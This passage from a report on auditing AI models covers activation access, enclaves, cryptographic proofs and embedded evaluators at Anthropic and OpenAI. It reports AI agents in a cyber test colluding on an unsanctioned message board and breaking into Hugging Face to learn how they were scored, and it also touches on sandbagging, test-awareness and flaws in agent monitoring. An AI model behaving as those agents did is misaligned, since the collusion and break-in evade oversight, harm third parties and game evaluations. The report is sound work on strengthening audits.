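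| Logging | Weight exfiltration and distillation, by helping the developer notice them | Secret tests |
| Expiry | Weight exfiltration through an old account | Repeating a test later |
| Caps on outgoing data | Weight exfiltration, and large-scale distillation | Exporting raw activations |

Most developers don't need to restrict auditors to reading activations, because edits to activations can be limited to a single run, as they are on NDIF. For the Dallas experiment, auditors would only need permission to strengthen or weaken one recognisable direction in the activations. The same permission would probably be enough to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested.

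A developer also has less reason to withhold layers when the analysis runs on its own servers. Early layers exposed the most text in Dong and colleagues' tests, so a developer should be careful about exporting activations from those layers. But a probe can read every layer without any activations leaving the servers. Some audits need more than one layer, so it seems better to restrict which layers an auditor can export than which ones the auditor's code can read.

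Aggregate results fit this arrangement well. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats distressed users could receive the share of conversations in which a probe detected a problem, without seeing any of the conversations. But the auditor then couldn't look at the cases behind the number. In the sandbagging game, the deception probes also reacted to one model's double negatives, and an auditor who saw only an average would have trouble noticing a mistake like that.

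Averages can still expose individuals. If an auditor asks for the average score of 1,000 conversations, and then for the average without one of them, the two answers together reveal the missing score. Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy, which prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. If every score is between 0 and 1, changing one conversation can move the average of *n* scores by at most 1/*n*. The standard method adds noise with an average size of

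1 / (*n* ε)

where ε is a number that the developer chooses, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the noise on an average of 1,000 scores is about 0.001, which hardly matters. On a single score it would be about 1, as large as the whole range. Noise therefore works much better on summaries of many conversations than on the activations from one, where Bell found no good compromise between privacy and usefulness. Each further question uses up some of the protection, so the developer also has to limit the number of questions or add more noise.

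When differential privacy is applied to the answers an auditor receives, its guarantee covers the individual records behind those answers, such as conversations. A developer shouldn't rely on it to protect weights, though Tlaie and Farrell suggest that it can also protect a model's structure.

Code review matters most for protecting the weights, and it is easier when the auditor's code can use only a limited set of operations. In principle, a reviewer could list everything an NNsight graph reads, changes and returns, which is much harder to do with ordinary research code. An auditor with a new method may have to wait for the review or rewrite the method using approved operations.

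Logs can help a developer discover a theft and work out what the thief took, though they can't prevent one. They can also help an auditor prove which tests it ran. Tlaie and Farrell propose logs that nobody can alter afterwards, so investigators don't have to trust records that one side keeps.

Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, which cause an auditor few problems until someone disputes the findings and the auditor needs to run the test again. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they wanted old versions of models to remain available, partly so that others could reproduce their results. A developer could close the account but keep the model version and the auditor's code, though it would then have another copy of the weights to guard.

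### How much data has to leave

A cap on outgoing data hinders bulk copying of the weights because weight files are so large. RAND includes hardware limits of this kind in the fourth of its five security levels. But activations also take up a lot of space, as a calculation for Llama 3.3 70B shows.

The model has 70.6 billion parameters. If each is a 16-bit number, which takes up 2 bytes, the weights take

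70.6 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 141 GB

Each token has a vector of 8,192 numbers at each of the model's 80 layers. One token's activations therefore take about 16 KB per layer, and for all the layers they take

8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 ≈ 1.3 MB

At that rate, the activations for about 108,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, take up as much space as the weights.

A cap low enough to prevent bulk copying of the weights will therefore also restrict the export of raw activations. Under a hypothetical cap of 1 GB for the whole audit, which is less than 1% of the size of the weights, the auditor could export activations from all layers for about 760 tokens, or from one layer for about 61,000.

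Most of what an auditor needs is far smaller. The table gives sizes for the same model, based on the largest training set in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection study (3,000 transcripts) and FAR.AI's training set (about 150,000 examples).

| What leaves the server | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One score for each of 3,000 transcripts | 6 KB |
| A simple probe for one layer | 16 KB |
| One vector from one layer for each of 3,000 transcripts | 49 MB |
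| One vector from each of six layers for 150,000 examples | 15 GB |
| All-layer activations for 108,000 tokens | 141 GB |
| The weights | 141 GB |

The 1 GB cap would hardly limit an auditor who trained the larger probe on the developer's servers. An auditor who exported the training examples to build the probe elsewhere would need at least 15 times that much, and more if the probe used several tokens from each example. The cap has to cover the whole audit, because exports under a daily limit could add up to a large amount over several weeks.

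However, the amount of data doesn't measure what someone can infer from it. The full logits for one token take about 257 KB in this model, 16 times as much as the final vector that the model computes them from, but they contain no additional information about the prompt. The activations for a ten-token message at one layer take only 164 KB, and in some experiments that kind of data was enough to recover the whole message. Even a very small output could disclose a model's hidden size, which is a single number.

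A cap on how much data leaves the servers is a good defence against copying the weights, but it does little to stop private text or design secrets from being exposed. To prevent that, the developer has to review what the results contain. The cap still helps if reviewers miss something, because it limits how much data a malicious program could hide in a table of scores.

### Who controls the test

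The main objection to this arrangement is that the developer has a great deal of control over its own audit. It can refuse to run an analysis, or read the auditor's prompts and train the model to pass. It could also run the analysis on a different model or alter the results. An auditor with a copy of the weights could avoid most of these problems. In the list of safeguards from Hurel and colleagues, the developer is responsible for every technical control.

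Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial of this approach at the French video site Dailymotion, using OpenMined's software. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the site's recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion gave them mock data, which they used to write their code. The company then reviewed the code, along with an explanation of what it would do, and allowed it to run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

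The auditors never saw the data, which spared both sides a long legal review. But in all of OpenMined's deployments until then, the system's owner could approve or reject every question. The trial showed that a company will answer some questions about its algorithm, but not whether Dailymotion would have approved a question with an embarrassing answer.

Several authors have suggested taking that decision away from the developer. Shevlane accepts that structured access could concentrate power in AI companies, but says governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. He adds that publishing the model wouldn't solve the problem, because people could then use it as they like but would have no say in how others use it. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party could make some decisions about access. Mozilla's *External researcher access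 to closed foundation models* (2024) calls on policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme.

Bucknall and Trager propose a board, independent of the company's own research, to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each request. They also consider an outside intermediary between developers and researchers, but warn that it could breach competition law or strengthen the leading companies. Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop, and give the example of a proposed US law that would make social media companies share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. That bill doesn't cover AI audits, but a similar law could.

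These proposals would help with refusals, but they wouldn't stop a developer from studying the auditor's tests. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is working on ways for researchers to keep their code private. But a developer can't review code it can't see, and code review is one of the main protections for the weights. The developer could perhaps review the operations and the form of the results while the auditor's prompts stayed hidden, but the prompts would still have to reach the model, which runs on the developer's machines.

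Auditors also have difficulty telling whether the results are genuine. Goyal and colleagues expect activations to be harder to fake than a single answer. If they are right, the results that are safest for the developer to release are also the easiest to fake, because an auditor who receives only an average score has very little to check. A developer that wants to release less therefore has to offer another reason to believe the results, such as proof from secure hardware or cryptography that it ran the right model.

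## Secure hardware and cryptographic audits

A developer that runs an audit on its own servers can read the auditor's tests, and the auditor has to take its word for which model it ran. Bucknall and colleagues describe a **mutual privacy problem**, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. Let hidden(*x*) be the set of things that *x* wants to hide, and needed(*x*) the set of things that *x* needs from the other side. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

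hidden(developer) ∩ needed(auditor)

hidden(auditor) ∩ needed(developer)

The first overlap might contain activations. The second might contain a record of the auditor's session, including the tests, because the developer wants to check that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits.

Auditors have good reasons to keep their tests secret from developers. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and to weaken their emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout. Tests can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that benchmark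 questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models examined. A developer can promise not to log an auditor's prompts, but the auditor has no good way to check.

Bucknall and colleagues reviewed proposals for secure audits in 2025 and found that most protected only the developer. For example, Casper and colleagues suggested safeguards that keep the weights on the developer's servers, where the developer can also watch the tests.

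Letting developers watch an audit could make it more effective. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. But auditors could probably get most of that help by sharing their approach without revealing the exact questions.

### How a secure enclave works

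A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic, the hardware also disables the debugging features that would let someone monitor or alter the computation.

The developer and the auditor can't tell from isolation alone which program is running inside, so the chip also produces an **attestation**. It computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key derived from secrets built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so each side can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. They also need to know which program the fingerprint belongs to. If the source code is public and always builds into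 the same file, anyone can build it and compare fingerprints.

The enclave creates a pair of keys and includes the public one in the attestation. The developer uses that key to encrypt the weights and sends them in, and the auditor does the same with the test questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave then runs the program that both sides approved, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

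Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can inspect a short program that compares two numbers, send it their balances and receive only the answer. An AI audit is harder because the program may itself contain secrets. The code that runs the model may include the developer's inventions, and the code that scores the answers may reveal the test. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

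According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection, so each side of the audit has a strong guarantee only if it believes that collusion is unlikely.

### Trials with real organisations

OpenMined tested a secure enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of its private models, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection. It hid the weights from AISI and the questions from Anthropic. AISI could still see the whole architecture, and, according to Beers and Toner, Anthropic saw the code that fed the questions to the model.

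The process took 28 minutes on a joint call. The two sides spent all but 71 seconds of that preparing and approving the computation, and the remainder moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results. A real model would take longer to load and run, but the negotiation would probably take longer too if either side had something to lose.

In 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit where Brundage works, ran one test using prompts on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, a group that makes AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind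 AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind couldn't see the responses either.

Some of this protection still depended on trusting Google. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody had inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all these gaps and plan to work on them. The pilot is good evidence that a developer will put a commercial model into an enclave for an outsider to test, but weaker evidence that the enclave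 would have kept the prompts secret if Google had tried to read them.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

The 2024 and Gemini pilots collected only the model's answers, but auditors can also use an enclave to analyze activations. Tlaie and Farrell called for secure audits of model internals in 2025, and Tlaie has since tested the idea at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The test used GLM-5.1, a downloadable model with about 744 billion parameters, and AISI's open-source software for recording activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that enclave protection slowed the analysis by about a third. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so it has an interest in the result.

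Ordinary use of a model is only about 5% to 7% slower in an enclave. Recording slows it more because the software makes the main processor send the graphics processor many small instructions, and the enclave has to encrypt the traffic between them. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better software to remove some of the delay. Even a slowdown of a third seems worth accepting for an audit that would otherwise not happen.

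Pour Demain's wider design would also let auditors change activations and compute gradients with respect to the input, so it could support experiments like the Dallas one. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, and a company that keeps its weights secret might be less willing to approve the same software.

Enclaves can also help users check that a company is offering the model that passed an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that publishes an audit's result with fingerprints of the model and the test. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave, a user can confirm that its fingerprint matches the published one. This would work even if a late change to the last layer made a comparison of logit signatures fail, but the developer would have to repeat the audit on the changed model.

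The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens on a graphics processor without an enclave. They thought that graphics processors with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times, and later measurements by Pour Demain suggest that it could be even lower.

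### When the protection fails

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the researchers used it to extract secret keys. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on the Intel and AMD enclaves. Developers rely on attestation when they send weights to a machine, and auditors rely on it when they trust the results, so a forged attestation could mislead either.

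AMD and Intel both replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide a fix, and Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remained out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive.

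Physical access to the machine therefore matters. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own building adds little risk to its weights, because it already keeps them there, but it might be able to open the hardware and read the auditor's questions. If the auditor hosts the enclave, the weights face the same risk. A data centre that neither side controls is better for both, although the Gemini pilot used Google's.

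Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more trustworthy, but it also puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak them.

Enclaves can also fail because of ordinary software mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits examined an enclave system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), it reports that before the launch it found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. This is a good argument for having outsiders test an audit enclave before anyone loads a valuable model into it.

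### Zero-knowledge proofs

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that someone ran a stated computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Neither side has to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the weights, which fixes the model without disclosing it. Let *w* be the weights, *c* the commitment, *x* the input and *F* the computation that the two sides agreed on. The developer then publishes the output *y* and a proof that it knows some *w* for which

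hash(*w*) = *c* and *F*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

The auditor checks the proof using only *c*, *x* and *y*. A developer that used other weights or invented the answer couldn't in practice produce a valid proof. The auditor learns nothing about *w* except what it can infer from *y*.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built complete audits this way. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. An auditor can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer computes it and proves the answer. One test audit checked whether any of about 1,000 training images resembled a copyright holder's work, and cost $108 in computing. Another trained a film recommendation model twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations, and cost $8,456.

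Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used small models. Their image classifiers had at most a few million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, although checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The auditor also learns the model's architecture. The method can't detect poisoned data (data altered to make the model misbehave) because the proof shows only that training used the committed dataset.

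In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved that models with secret weights achieved stated scores on public inputs. Such a proof would stop a developer from inventing a score, but not from training on the questions. Bucknall and colleagues criticise both designs for letting the developer see the whole audit.

Cryptographic proofs for language models have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. *Sable* (2026) describes proofs for Qwen2.5-32B that are 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM's, partly because of better hardware. At the rates given in *Sable*, zkLLM would take about a week to prove 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each for a model with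 13 billion parameters. Sable would take 6 to 10 hours to prove the same number for a model with 32 billion.

Sable's proofs don't yet hide the weights, so they are unsuitable for a closed model. But *Sable* also gives results for FlashProve, which does hide them and runs at a similar speed on a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). That now seems too pessimistic for an audit with a few thousand prompts.

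Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the operations the paper covers took 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, and committing to the weights took about half an hour. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats verifiable claims about how a company produced its model, including which data it used, as a longer-term goal.

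Auditors could in principle use zero-knowledge proofs to check claims about activations. A probe requires far less computation than the model, so a developer that can already prove a run of the model could probably prove the probe's score too with little extra computation. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that might help, because it proves each layer separately and commits to the activations that pass between layers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed a method that allows any function of the weights, but they didn't test a probe.

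Some faster proofs expose information that developers wanted to keep private. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking one path through the network instead of the whole computation. The developer can commit to all the numbers in a run in about 6 milliseconds, but the proof is a file of about 3.4 megabytes that contains some of the model's activations and weights. This is a tiny fraction of the model, but a developer using the method would have to track how much it had disclosed over many proofs.

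### Computing on shared or encrypted secrets

**Secure multi-party computation** splits each secret into shares that look random. If the secret is 20, one party might hold 13 and another 7, and neither can work out the total alone. To add two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the parties must exchange messages, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every token. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimated that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, might take up to 5 petabytes of messages, which would cost $450,000 in cloud fees.

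**Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. If *E* is the encryption and *D* the decryption,

*D*(*E*(*a*) ⊕ *E*(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

where ⊕ is an operation that anyone can perform without the secret key. A similar operation does multiplication. An auditor could encrypt its prompts, have the developer run the model on them unread, and then decrypt the answers. This would protect the tests without any special hardware, but the auditor would still need separate proof that the developer had used the right model.

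Bicakci judges homomorphic encryption several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models, and multi-party computation has similar problems. He suggests running the model in an enclave and using these methods only for small, sensitive steps, such as adding up scores.

### What the agreed output still reveals

All these tools hide the computation, but none limits what the agreed output reveals. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an audit could consist of simply revealing the training data, in which case a developer might decline to take part. An enclave that returned activations from users' conversations, or full logits in bulk, would expose as much as an ordinary interface. A developer therefore still needs the output controls it would use on its own servers.

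Hiding the tests makes some of those controls harder to apply. In the Gemini pilot, some prompts concerned weapons, but Google DeepMind could read neither the prompts nor the responses. A dishonest evaluator could use such a session to get dangerous help or to collect answers for training an imitation of the model. A developer could reduce the risk by letting the enclave release only total scores, but AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves, which they couldn't have done from total scores alone. For sensitive subjects, choosing the evaluator carefully may be safer than relying on the enclave.

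Attestation also doesn't show that the audit was good. Bicakci stresses that it certifies which model processed which input, not whether the model's decision was right. A lie detector that fails on unfamiliar lies will also fail in an enclave, even if the attestation for its scores is valid.

| Design | Hidden from the auditor | Hidden from the developer | Analysis of internals | Largest model shown |
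|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's code on the developer's servers | Weights, and any activations the developer doesn't release | Nothing | Whatever the developer approves | 405 billion parameters (an open model on NDIF) |
| Enclave in the Gemini pilot | Weights and some code | Prompts and responses | Not tried | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size not public) |
| Enclave in Pour Demain's design | Weights | Tests | Reading activations works; the design also includes changing them and input gradients | 744 billion parameters |
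| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights, but not always the architecture | Nothing, in the 2024 designs | Possible in principle | 13 billion parameters with zkLLM; larger with FlashProve |
| Multi-party computation | Weights | Tests | Possible in principle | Cost estimate for an eight-layer image network |
| Homomorphic encryption | Weights | Tests | Possible in principle | Impractical for large language models |

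An auditor who needs activations from a very large model, and wants to keep the tests secret, should probably choose an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs are better for a smaller number of important claims that people may want to recheck years later. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends these proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography, and enclaves when they are willing to trust hardware.

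According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind audits more than the computing does. NIST and OpenMined are working together on evaluations that protect both sides, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Such standards could spare each new pair of organisations from negotiating everything again. The largest models need many linked enclaves, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those enclaves could itself leak proprietary information about the model.

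## Auditors working inside the company, and the rules that govern them

A secure enclave lets an auditor and a developer work together with little trust between them. An embedded evaluation needs more trust, because the evaluators work in the developer's offices and on its computers for weeks or months. The developer vets them, agrees with them on what they will study, and checks their report for confidential information before they publish it.

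Activations are fairly easy to protect when auditors work inside the company, because the data never has to leave the company's machines. That matters given the two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. Auditors who can read training records and question the people who built the model are also harder to fool with a substitute model. But the company can watch what auditors do on its machines, including their tests, and auditors can still remember what they saw after they leave.

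### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September and urged other frontier developers to do the same.

The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publish its analysis of the company's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as the exact reproduction of confidential intellectual property, but it makes the final decision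 on what belongs in those categories.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It says that evaluators also work with other companies and might accidentally leak something. It considers architectural details especially risky to share and usually not very useful for assessing risk, but may share them with explicit internal approval when they are clearly relevant.

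The exclusion of architecture could restrict access to activations, because raw activations reveal the number and width of a model's layers. But METR's access is supposed to be close to that of Anthropic's risk team, and the company's own staff have used activations to study whether its models notice tests. Anthropic could satisfy both rules by letting METR run probes through a tool that hides the model's dimensions. It is unclear whether METR can work with raw activations, so "employee-like access" doesn't necessarily mean white-box access.

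METR's arrangement is the deepest of three levels that Anthropic offers.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | What Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Anything outside the redaction categories, plus an opinion on whether the redactions were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees, including how training and safeguards work | About the same as at level 2 |

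A company can also share a great deal of information with outside reviewers without having them work inside the company. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received the unredacted text and 110 extra pages, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic also answered more than 70 further questions over two months. However, Anthropic could veto the review, so SecureBio had no guaranteed right to publish its conclusions.

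### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has published three long assessments of Anthropic since the announcement, but none is a clean test of the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they began their review before the announcement and worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

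The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. After reading the private report's descriptions of past incidents of worrying behaviour and how the company's monitoring had responded, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the passages it had withheld.

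The other two assessments came out on 5 November. They drew on more than eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

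None of that evidence requires access to activations, yet it was sensitive enough for Anthropic to redact most of what METR had found most informative. METR discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the categories announced in October. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

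In its companion assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This public disagreement with Anthropic by an evaluator with deep access is encouraging, although readers can't judge it fully without the private evidence.

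British MPs have tried to get that evidence. Byrne (2026) writes in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic had declined to give his parliamentary committee the unredacted report because its contents could speed up other developers. Byrne accepts that this may be a reason not to publish it, but argues that the company could still show it to MPs in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

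### Who can examine internals at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The company was already working with two of them, METR and Apollo Research. The other two were Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals.

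*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a mostly critical commentary, quotes the announced terms at length. The table combines those terms with what Apollo and Transluce published themselves.

| Assessor | What it studies | Main access | Are internals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | No |
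| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Outputs from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | No |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, past transcripts and safety documents | No |

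Goodfire is therefore the only one with an announced role analysing model internals. Apollo will receive the tools and computing power it needs for independent tests. This might include access to activations, but the terms don't guarantee it. Apollo has argued that evaluators should get activations by default when a model may recognise that it is being tested, so it probably accepted less access than it wanted.

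Goodfire is also the least like an outside auditor. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI's leaders considered buying the company, which Anthropic backs. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire turned the offer down.

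Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer. But outsiders can't yet expect much independent evidence from this programme about what those models represent internally, because the assessors that mainly report to the public have no announced access to activations. The arrangement also means that a developer can trust outsiders with a model's internals without letting them use those internals in an audit.

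Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, and Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

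### A six-day investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let METR investigate. Three METR researchers worked for six days on seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on, and they did not query the main model involved.

Even so, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

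The first two findings concern what the agents did, which an investigator can learn from records. The last concerns why they did it, so the team's inability to query the model matters more. A team that could rerun the model might have changed the scoring information the agents had and checked whether they still attacked. With access to activations, the team could also have looked for a motive that the agents didn't write down. Six days would probably have been too short for much of this, so the lack of time and of permission to run the model probably limited the team more than the lack of activations.

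Auditors can still find serious faults in a short visit when the question is narrow. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had earlier spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic.

### The price of working inside

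Embedded evaluators accept restrictions, most obviously redaction, that they wouldn't face if they tested a public model from their own offices. Apollo agreed that OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but couldn't ask it to remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Transluce let OpenAI request redactions of any non-public information. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one.

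Both kept the right to explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. These explanations help readers distinguish "we found no problem" from "we couldn't check", but readers still can't check the missing evidence. An evaluator may also struggle to describe a redaction without revealing the secret. METR had this difficulty with some of Anthropic's redactions.

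Transluce's terms offer a partial remedy. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. The committee can compare the public report with the private one, which an ordinary reader can't do. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. A parliamentary committee such as Byrne's would be more independent, but probably less able to judge which technical details are worth hiding.

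Restrictions on talking to staff may matter as much as redactions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company influence over whether Apollo can publish an employee's warning.

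NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

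OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Von Arx's complaint, because someone can have deep access to a model and still not know which questions to ask about it.

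Security is one argument for keeping evaluators out of Slack, because researchers' messages contain a lot of know-how and are hard to sort in advance. But a company that cared mainly about trade secrets would be more willing to share activations than messages, and most of the assessors have not been promised access to either.

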